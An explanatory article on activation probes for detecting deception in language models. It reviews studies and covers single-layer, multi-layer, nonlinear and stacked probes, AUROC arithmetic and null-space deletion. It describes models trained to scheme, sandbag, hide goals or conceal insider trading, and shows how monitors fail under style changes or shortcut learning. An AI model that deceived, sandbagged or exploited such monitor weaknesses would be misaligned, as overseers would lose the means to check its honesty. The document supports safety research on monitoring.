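# Multi-layer, nonlinear and ensemble probes for signals that one linear probe misses

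## What a probe is and why one layer may not be enough

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of what the network is processing. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged. Researchers use probes on language models to check whether the activations carry information such as whether a sentence is true or an answer is honest. The usual probe is linear and reads a single layer. Newer methods combine several probes, read several layers together, or use a small nonlinear classifier to try to catch signals that the usual probe misses.

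A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors at other positions, and adds it to that position's vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its values after a given layer are the activations that most probes read. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist to the end, although later layers can cancel it.

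Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers for each token at each layer (Kumar, 2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*). A 100-token answer therefore produces about 33 million residual-stream values, and a probe at one layer and one token receives only 5,376 of them.

### The linear probe

Layer-by-layer linear probing goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition models, without influencing the models themselves. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell at nearly every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones, since each receives only the previous layer's output. The falling error therefore means that deeper layers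 represent the information in a form that a weighted sum can read. When a linear probe fails at some layer, the information may be absent or may be present in another form.

For a yes-or-no label such as deceptive or honest, the linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit w and b, converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and minimises the average of

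loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training examples, with y = 1 for deceptive and y = 0 for honest. A deceptive example costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting quirks of the training set.

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to w get the same score, however far apart they are.

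An answer has many tokens, so the researcher also has to decide which ones to read. Kumar reads the last token of the response. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, average the activations over the whole response before scoring. Others score every token and average the scores. Both kinds of averaging give the same score for a fixed linear probe, because the mean of w·h + b is w times the mean of h, plus b, but they generally give different scores for a nonlinear probe.

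### Two measures of success

The most common measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives four deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.8 score above all five honest ones, the answer at 0.6 scores above four, and the answer at 0.3 scores above three. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 deceptive–honest pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the classes but ranks them in the wrong order.

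A deployed monitor needs a threshold as well as a ranking. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of deceptive answers the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag a fixed share of honest ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags one honest answer in five (a 20% false-positive rate) and catches three of the four deceptive ones, so recall is 75%. If no false alarm is acceptable, the threshold has to rise to 0.7, and recall drops to 50%. Papers often report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but at that rate a monitor screening a million honest answers a day would still raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

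### Why read activations at all

The case for probes is strongest for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals while behaving as its developers want. An aligned model and a scheming one could give identical answers, and a monitor that reads only those answers could not tell them apart. A detector would need some other input, and the model's activations are the obvious candidate.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a small version of this situation with two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens together, not a standard linear probe. Its median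 AUROC over eight fine-tuned models was 0.908. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to admitting and denying, did about as well, at 0.913. The researchers who made these models trained the goals in on purpose, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to detect in the activations.

### The single-layer starting point

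*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the reference point for deception probes. Its linear probes were trained on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, using two datasets. The first consists of plain factual statements, each given to the model once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the probe has to tell from the activations which instruction came before the statement, and training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out true or false. The second dataset consists of short role-play scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

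The tests were much harder than the training data. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

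These numbers call for caution because the AUROC is calculated with honest answers from the deception scenarios, while the threshold for 1% false positives is set on chats unrelated to deception. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, repeated the Llama experiment and got an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% on the role-play set, which they regard as a match. They then trained similar probes on Chinese models and report a recall of 90.1% but an AUROC of only 0.817 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Those two figures can't come from the same set of honest answers, since 90.1% recall at 1% false positives implies an AUROC of at least 0.89. The probe was evidently better at telling role-play lies from everyday chat than from honest answers in similar scenes, and the second task is closer to what a monitor for scheming has to do.

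The Llama probe reads layer 22 of 80, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts at 27.5% of the model's depth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retrained the instruction-pair probe and tested it on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They ordinarily pick the layer by AUROC on held-out training data, which would have given layer 4. They thought that would put the probe at a disadvantage, so they picked the layer on separate role-play data, in line with the original study. This gave layer 22, where the AUROC on the characters' falsehoods was 0.862. The two sides of the training contrast are probably too easy to tell apart for training data to guide the choice. On a smaller Llama model, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language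 Models* reports cross-validated AUROCs of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, which gives little reason to prefer one over another.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%. But they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so their result does not cover a layer as early as the fourth.

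Even among reasonable depths, the best one can change with the lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained logistic probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths and ran them on four sets of lies:

| What the model lies about | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| A property of itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
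| The answer to a multiple-choice question on hazardous science | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer is better for the first two sets and far worse for the third, so using only one layer means worse results on at least one set. The failure in the last row is different because the probe's scores are reversed. Flipping their sign would turn an AUROC of 0.13 into 0.87, so both layers carry a usable signal.

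### Four ways to miss a signal

The standard detector uses one direction at one layer. It can miss a signal that is spread across layers, lies along many directions within a layer, is a nonlinear function of the activation, or differs between kinds of deception. These problems need different remedies.

When a signal is spread over layers, each layer may hold only part of the evidence, and the remedy is to combine them. A per-layer ensemble fits a separate probe at each layer and averages their scores, with or without weights. Stacking fits a second small classifier on those scores. A concatenated-layer probe joins the activations of several layers into one long vector and fits a single probe to it. Combining layers is necessary if they hold different fragments of the signal. If they hold copies of it, one well-chosen layer is enough, and combining mainly reduces the risk of picking a poor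 one. Kumar's results on instructed lies look more like copies, since the 95% interval for the best layer on Gemma 3 4B runs from 1 to 32, out of 34.

**Many directions in one layer.** A linear probe can read a signal spread over thousands of coordinates, since w can weight all of them at once, but it picks up the signal less well when different examples carry it along different directions. Suppose half of the lies shift the activation by one unit along a direction u, and the other half by one unit along a perpendicular direction v. A probe pointing halfway between u and v registers only 0.71 of a unit for either half, against the same background noise. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe, deleted its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100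 in larger ones, though redundant copies of one signal could also produce a high count. The remedy is to keep more dimensions. One probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested keeps two, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether its wording is affirmative or negated, because a single truth direction tends to confuse falsehood with negation.

A linear probe can miss a signal that is a nonlinear function of the activation. For example, one coordinate might be +1 when the model believes a claim and −1 when it does not, while another is +1 when the model asserts the claim and −1 when it denies it. The model is lying when the two disagree. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on these two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The product of the coordinates, however, is negative for a lie and positive for an honest statement. An MLP probe, which has one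 or more hidden layers between input and score, can represent this rule. So can a quadratic probe, which adds products of coordinates to the weighted sum. The language model may already have compared the two coordinates and represented the result along a separate direction, in which case a linear probe suffices. If it has not, the nonlinear probe may be computing the comparison rather than reading a result the model has already computed.

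Bluffing, concealing and lying under pressure may appear differently in a model's activations, so a probe trained on one may do poorly on another. To address this, Natarajan and colleagues trained specialised probes on instructions written for particular types of deception and ran them on ten test sets. The default probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best all-round probe, chosen on a few held-out examples, reached 0.721, and picking the best specialised probe separately for each test set gave 0.797. This last figure overstates the method's performance because the probes were chosen using the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain remains if the type of deception is known in advance. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a set of lies told under pressure, using a probe trained on instructions about that type of lying.

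A poor score does not prove that any of these four things has happened. Yoo and Skapars trained a linear probe on role-play at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and got an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging. A linear probe fitted to sandbagging examples at the same layer reached 0.869. When they restricted the role-play probe to about 14 components of the activations, selected using labelled sandbagging examples, its AUROC rose to 0.832. One direction at one layer was nearly enough, but the role-play data had led the probe to the wrong one. von Klinski and colleagues saw something similar with the instruction-pair probe at layer 22. Its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 once true and false answers both followed the same character prompt, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from recognising the prompt. More layers or a more flexible classifier would not obviously have helped in either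 case, since the same shortcut would still have worked on the training data.

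## How to tell whether a signal is spread out, and what the tests show

Researchers look for a spread-out signal in three main ways. They fit a probe at every layer, delete the direction a probe has found and check whether another direction works, or limit a probe to a few directions and measure how much worse it performs. It is easy to read too much into the results of all three.

### Layer sweeps

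A layer sweep fits a separate linear probe at each layer and compares their scores on held-out examples. A sharp peak suggests that one well-chosen layer is enough. A plateau shows that many layers carry a usable signal, but not whether they carry the same one. Suppose probes at two layers each catch 80 of 100 lies. Combining them gains nothing if both miss the same 20, but if they miss 20 different lies each, at least one probe catches each lie. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the probes' errors example by example, which neither of the two sweeps described next does.

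Boxo and colleagues tested six Qwen 2.5 models, four of them ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two of them DeepSeek reasoning versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model wrote persuasive arguments for the right or the wrong answer to exam questions, and the researchers trained a logistic probe on the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then fell slightly. Peak accuracy was under 70% for the smallest models, about 80% for the larger chat models and 90% for DeepSeek 7B.

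Kumar's sweep of four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, gave a quite different result from the Qwen experiment. In every model the AUROC passes 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers and stays above 0.996 from 30% depth onwards. The likely reason is that the label coincided with an instruction. Kumar's models lied because a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, told them to answer falsely. A probe could succeed by recognising that instruction, which is detectable almost from the first layer. In the Qwen experiment the prompt had the same wording whether the assigned answer was right or wrong, so early layers contained little that a probe could use.

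Kumar's checks support this reading. Between 29 and 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers contained the correct answer, and on the two models where Kumar scored these answers separately, the probe detected them as well as it detected real lies (AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both groups). The probe was detecting that the model had been told to lie. A plateau like this one may therefore mean only that the label was easy to predict.

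### Deleting one direction after another

The second test is iterative null-space projection. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it to remove gender information from word vectors, and it works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe and call its weight vector w₁.
2. Remove from every activation its component along w₁.
3. Fit a new probe, w₂, to what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than guessing.

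Removing direction wᵢ means multiplying the activation by the matrix

Pᵢ = I − wᵢwᵢᵀ / ‖wᵢ‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Pᵢ turns wᵢ itself into zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. After k rounds the activation is

hₖ = Pₖ ⋯ P₂P₁h

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier directions, because nothing is left along them for a probe to use. The number of usable directions is the number of rounds before the probes do no better than guessing.

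The figures of about 20 for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B come from that count. The procedure can't ensure that the classifiers detect deception and not some feature correlated with it, although Boxo and colleagues present it as a reliability check for that purpose. If arguments for wrong answers are also vaguer or more repetitive, each of those differences can add another usable direction and raise the count.

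Even without such correlates, the procedure can count more than one direction when the classes differ along only one. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is s + n and another is n, where s is +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and n is background variation, such as the topic. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n and leaves s. Deleting that direction leaves the sum of the two coordinates, s + 2n. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a second probe on that sum still gets an AUROC of 0.76, so the procedure counts two directions. But lies and honest answers differ on average only in the first coordinate, and deleting that coordinate would have left only n.

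Sampling error also increases the number of rounds needed to delete a signal. With a few hundred examples and thousands of coordinates, a fitted direction is only a rough estimate. If each fitted direction is 60 degrees away from the remaining difference between the classes, each deletion leaves 87% of that difference, and about a quarter remains after ten rounds.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because the logistic loss is convex, so a probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. If both classes have the same mean, the probe gives both the same score there, and always guessing that score does at least as well as the probe. With two classes there is only one difference between means, so deleting one direction is enough, however many rounds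 the iterative procedure takes.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that deleting one direction, the difference between the means, removed the linear gender signal from word vectors, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15 rounds. The paper also reproduced the side effects of the extra rounds by deleting random directions. On a task with 18 parts of speech, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and a probe could still do better than guessing.

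The theorem holds for every yes-or-no label, so none of this shows that deception is simple. The theorem also concerns average loss, not ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. For example, if honest answers all score 0, while three-quarters of lies score +1 and the rest score −3, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. Nonlinear information also survives deletion. After 35 rounds of deletion on the word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but Ravfogel and colleagues could still recover gender 85% of the time with a small neural network.

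The count can also understate redundancy. A comment under the LessWrong post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes a vector in which every coordinate holds the same quantity plus a tiny independent error. Subtracting the average from each coordinate removes all the information, so a procedure that found the average first would count one direction, even though any single coordinate would have predicted the quantity almost as well. The number of rounds the signal survives depends heavily on which direction each fit happens to find.

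So the figure of nearly 100 shows that a probe could still find a usable signal after losing its best direction. That may be good for robustness, but it doesn't show that a detector needs 100 directions. The growth with model size is also hard to interpret, because the larger models started from higher accuracy and so had further to fall. A useful control would be to plant an artificial signal of the same strength along one known direction and count how many rounds it survives. Boxo and colleagues report no such control.

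### Principal components and the single-direction hypothesis

Kumar took the opposite approach and tested how much worse a probe does when it can use only a few directions. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. Two other datasets of the same size contain role-play and answers that contradict the model's apparent beliefs.

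The directions come from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Kumar reduced each activation to its first k components and fitted a logistic probe to those k numbers. On the factual questions, at each model's best layer, the AUROCs were:

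| Probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 components | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MLP probe | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

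Kumar concludes from the first row that the single-direction hypothesis is "decisively rejected". Kumar formally states this hypothesis as the claim that one vector w predicts deception through w·h + b. The ordinary linear probe scores activations with exactly this formula and is nearly perfect in all four models, so its row contradicts Kumar's conclusion, at least for lies of this one kind.

Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels. Suppose the topic of a question shifts activations by 10 units along one direction, and the instruction to lie shifts them by 1 unit along a perpendicular one. The first component will follow the topic, so a probe limited to it will do no better than chance, even though a probe that can use any direction may separate the classes perfectly. The low scores in the first row show that the direction for lying isn't the direction of greatest variance, and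 there was no strong reason to expect that it would be.

The probes with more components also use only one direction each. A logistic probe on five components computes a weighted sum of five weighted sums of coordinates, which is itself a single weighted sum of coordinates. Adding components enlarges the set of directions that training can choose from. The table does show that a good direction lies within the top five or ten components, which is useful because a probe with ten weights is far less prone to overfitting than one with thousands.

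A fairer test would compare the best single direction with a probe that can use several directions nonlinearly, such as the MLP probe in the last row. The MLP probe gains at most 0.001, but the scores were already so close to 1 that there was little room to improve.

Kumar's better argument against a universal direction is that probes trained on one of the three datasets often fail on the others. This suggests that different kinds of deception have different directions, but not that any one kind needs several.

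### A significance test that cannot succeed

Kumar also tested whether the signal forms a statistically significant subspace, meaning a small set of directions that stand out from noise. The test takes the difference between the deceptive and honest activations for each question, then computes how much these differences vary along their principal components. It repeats this 1,000 times with the signs of the differences flipped at random. A component counts as significant if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the variances from the randomised versions.

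No component passed in the pooled data for all four models or in any single dataset at 4B and 27B. Kumar infers that the signal consists of many weak features, each below the significance threshold, and that a probe adds them up.

The test could hardly have found a significant component, provided each flip reverses a whole difference vector, which is the usual procedure. Suppose the signal is as clear as possible, so that lying shifts every activation by the same vector u. All the differences then equal u, and their variance around their mean is zero. Flipping half of them to −u makes them vary strongly along u. The randomised data therefore have a larger first component than the real data because the real signal is so consistent. If the analysis doesn't subtract the mean first, flipping signs changes nothing, since a vector and its negative contribute equally to the sum of squares. Either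 way, the real first component can't clearly exceed the randomised ones. In Kumar's results, the ratio of the real first component to the threshold ranges from 0.798 to 1.000 and never exceeds 1, as expected. The null result is therefore no evidence for a distributed encoding. A third hypothesis, that deceptive activations form a cone, also remains untested, because Kumar's tests for it depended on finding significant components first.

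The fourth hypothesis was that probes only detect how uncertain the model is about its next token. The evidence against this one is much stronger. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between probe score and uncertainty (measured as entropy) never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the activations that tracks entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Changes of style

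Small changes to the prompt lowered the near-perfect scores. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a five-year-old, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The original probe's average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B, which is no better than chance. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probe relied on.

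Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the unseen styles. They were still linear probes on a single layer, so the signal was not too spread out for such a probe to read, and the earlier failure must have had another cause.

Kumar credits the recovery to the varied training data, but most of it seems to come from moving the 27B model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34 in the second experiment. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, against 0.485 at layer 27, and Kumar attributes this difference to the change of layer. Adding styles raised the average by only 0.062. Some other difference between the experiments may also have contributed, because the 4B baseline on the same four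 styles rose from 0.78 to 0.916 with no reported change of layer.

Scores on the clean data had not shown that layer 27 was a poor choice. Nearly every layer in the second half of the network had an excellent score, so picking the highest was close to picking at random.

### When one early layer is enough

At the opposite extreme, a single early layer can separate the classes perfectly. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe trained to distinguish the two versions' activations reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. Only Pythia-1.4B, the smallest and oldest of the five, required a late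 layer, with an AUROC of 0.9997 at layer 23.

The probe compared two models with different weights, and any difference in weights will alter the activations. It may therefore have detected that difference rather than a simple mark of dishonesty that any layer can show. Zolfaghari tested this by training two further versions on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe also distinguished those, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 in all five models.

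Zolfaghari argues that this training fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular (their average cosine similarity is below 0.05). This is weak evidence, because each pair of fine-tuned models could have its own fingerprint. The honest and dishonest versions would then differ by their own fingerprint, which could be nearly perpendicular to the control pair's simply because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always are.

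The same procedure reached only 0.72 to 0.84 at the best layer of the original models, which had no further training. A monitor would probably score closer to these figures, since it has to separate honest from dishonest answers by one model and has no differently trained version to compare it with.

Rewording the test questions lowered the fine-tuned probes' scores to between 0.52 and 0.59. This is hard to reconcile with their near-perfect transfer to a different exam in four of the five models, but Zolfaghari notes that the rewording test may have used versions trained with different settings. Either way, the perfect early-layer scores provide little evidence about where a model would represent a lie.

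Zolfaghari's study does have a useful result on effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations' variance is spread. Effective rank fell to about 1.06 in an early layer of Llama and Qwen, but never dropped below 93 in Gemma-2-9B. A single linear direction separated the classes perfectly in all three models. So a signal can be readable along one direction even when the variance is spread over many, a distinction the principal-component test misses.

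### Telling the causes apart

When a single-layer probe fails, the signal may be spread out, the layer may be a bad choice, or the training data may be too narrow. The most informative check is to refit the probe on labelled examples of the kind it failed on, holding some out for testing.

**Same layer, new data.** The researcher first fits the same kind of linear probe at the same layer to the new examples. If this probe does well, a single direction already captured the signal, but the original data led the original probe to a different direction. The remedy is more varied training data.

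*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) provides an especially clean case. Its first probes were trained only on contexts where the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, so a probe could follow either. In deceptive contexts, the two answers differed and the probes scored near zero. Linear probes fitted to a mixture of both contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same final layer. Yoo and Skapars's sandbagging result is a similar case, but their refitted probe was still well short of perfect, so other causes may have contributed.

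**Another layer.** If the refitted probe fails at the original layer but works at another, the layer was the problem, and a better one can be chosen using validation data that resemble the intended use. Moustafa and colleagues found that the best depth can differ between kinds of lie, so no fixed rule, such as two-thirds of the way through the model, will always work. Changing the layer doesn't always help. When Kumar took the probes that had failed on other datasets and retrained them at the layer best suited to the target, their average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B, which rules out layer choice as the main cause of those failures.

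**Several layers together.** If a signal is spread over layers, every single-layer probe should do only moderately well, even after refitting, and a probe that combines layers should clearly beat the best of them on held-out examples. Both kinds of probe must use the same training examples, and the best single layer must be chosen on separate validation data. Otherwise, a combined probe trained on better data can look like proof of a spread-out signal.

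Two other patterns suggest problems within a layer. If separate probes for each kind of lie work well but a single probe for all of them does not, the kinds are probably represented along different directions. If linear probes fail at every layer, even when combined, but a small nonlinear probe succeeds, the signal may be nonlinear, or the probe may be computing the answer itself. If every probe fails, the signal may be absent or there may be too few examples.

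So far, narrow data and badly chosen layers appear to explain more of the failures than spread-out signals do. The probes that recovered in these experiments were still linear and read only one layer. Natarajan and colleagues' finding that instruction wording has a large effect also supports this. In their comparison, the choice of which tokens to read explained only 0.6% of the variation, even less than the choice of layer. But nearly all of this evidence concerns lies that researchers requested or trained into a model. The refitting check needs labelled examples of the behaviour, and nobody has these for a model that schemes of its own accord.

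## Combining scores from several probes

The least compute-intensive way to use several layers is to keep the single-layer probes and combine their scores. The same method works for several probes on one layer, each trained on a different kind of deception. In both cases the gain depends mostly on whether the probes make different mistakes.

### Averaging and stacking

Let s₁, …, sₖ be the scores that k probes give to one answer. A per-layer ensemble averages them:

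s̄ = (s₁ + s₂ + ⋯ + sₖ) / k

Scores from different layers can have very different scales, so it helps to divide each layer's scores by their standard deviation before averaging. Otherwise the layer with the largest scores dominates. Some layers may also carry too little signal to be worth including. Hollinsworth and colleagues built linear and MLP ensembles that leave out every layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more (predicting 50:50 every time gives a loss of 0.69).

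Stacking replaces the equal weights with fitted ones. A second logistic regression takes the k scores as its input and computes

p = σ(v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + ⋯ + vₖsₖ + c)

where σ is the logistic function that converts a score into a probability, and training chooses the weights v and the constant c. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses this formula to combine small nonlinear probes, one for each layer, and recomputes the probability token by token as the model reasons.

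If the first-stage probes are linear, the stacked score is still a weighted sum of the activations at all the layers involved, so it can't represent a rule that depends on how two layers' activations interact. But the second stage has only 63 parameters to fit for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, while a linear probe on the joined activations of all the layers has more than 333,000.

A first-stage probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a second stage trained on its scores for those examples can overfit. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) avoids this with cross-fitting. It fits the first-stage classifiers to part of the training data and uses them to score the rest, repeating this with different splits until every training example has a score from a classifier that was not fitted to it. It then trains the second stage on those scores.

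The same paper uses stacking to measure what a model's hidden states add to features of its output. It fits the second stage with and without the hidden-state score, keeping everything else the same. A researcher could use this design to test whether a second layer adds anything to the first.

### Why correlated probes add little

A simple model shows how much averaging can gain. Suppose each probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the average score is d′ higher for lies than for honest answers. This gap, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the class separation. If one lie and one honest answer are drawn at random, the difference between their scores has mean d′ and variance 2, so

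AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Averaging k equally good probes leaves the gap between the class means at d′ but reduces the noise around them. If every pair of probes has correlation ρ within each class, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. Dividing d′ by the square root of that variance gives the new separation:

d′ₐᵥ = d′ · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

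With independent errors (ρ = 0), the separation grows with the square root of k. With perfectly correlated errors (ρ = 1), it doesn't grow at all. For any ρ above zero it can never exceed d′/√ρ, however many probes go into the average. Starting from d′ = 1.5, the formulas give these AUROCs:

| Correlation ρ | One probe | Six probes | Unlimited probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.856 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
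| 0.5 | 0.856 | 0.918 | 0.933 |
| 0.8 | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.882 |
| 0.95 | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.862 |

Neuroscientists know this limit from studying populations of neurons. Single neurons often detect a weak stimulus about as well as the whole visual system does, which is puzzling if the brain can average over many of them. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes correlated noise as one explanation. In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception*, laser stimulation increased neurons' firing rates and made their activity less correlated. Together these changes raised the calculated upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio by 20.1%, whereas the higher firing rates alone would have raised it by 10.6%.

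Probes on adjacent layers are likely to have highly correlated errors, as in the lower rows of the table. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so most of what causes errors in a probe at layer 20 is still there at layer 21. Spacing the layers further apart should lower the correlation, but probes trained on the same examples can still learn the same shortcut, such as recognising an instruction to lie, and then they raise the same false alarms at every depth.

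The ρ in the formula is the correlation within each class. The correlation over the whole dataset is higher because both probes give lies higher scores. For example, two probes with independent errors and a d′ of 1.5 would have a correlation of 0.36 over a balanced dataset. To estimate the gain from averaging, a researcher should therefore correlate the scores separately for lies and for honest answers.

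The formula also applies only to equally good probes. When one probe is better, averaging can give a lower AUROC than using that probe alone. Suppose one probe has d′ = 1.5, another has d′ = 1.0, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The better probe alone has an AUROC of 0.856, but the average has 0.824. The best weighted sum reaches 0.861, and it gives the weaker probe a negative weight. The two probes mostly share the same noise, so subtracting some of the weaker score removes more noise than signal. Stacking can find such weights if it has enough data. Because a useful probe can get a negative weight, you can't tell much from the sign of a stacking weight about whether a layer carries evidence of lying.

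### Stacked probes on harmful prompts

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) tested stacking on nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. The task was to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in seven safety benchmarks. The probes read the last token of the prompt at every layer. This task is easier than detecting deception in one important respect, because a reader can see a harmful request in the text.

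Sim and Park turned the activation at each layer into a single number in three ways:

- The linear score comes from an ordinary logistic probe.
- The class-mean score measures how much closer the activation is to the average harmless prompt than to the average harmful one.
- The neighbour score makes the same comparison with the eight nearest harmless and the eight nearest harmful training prompts.

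Each prompt has three profiles, which show how its scores change with depth. The Geometry-Lite method describes each profile with 13 features, such as its final value, its lowest value, the share of layers on the harmful side of the boundary and the first layer where the profile crosses that boundary. A logistic regression on all 39 features makes the prediction.

Sim and Park compared this with plain stacking of the linear scores, and with stacking of each layer's projection onto the line between the class means. They also trained a small recurrent network on the differences between successive layers' activations. The best single layer, chosen on validation data, served as the baseline. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

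| Method | AUROC, all prompts | AUROC, hard subset | Recall at 3% false positives, all prompts | AUROC, benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.564 | 0.842 |
| Stacked class-mean scores | 0.911 | 0.854 | 0.466 | 0.889 |
| Recurrent network on layer differences | 0.945 | 0.871 | 0.567 | 0.897 |
| Stacked linear scores | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.641 | 0.889 |
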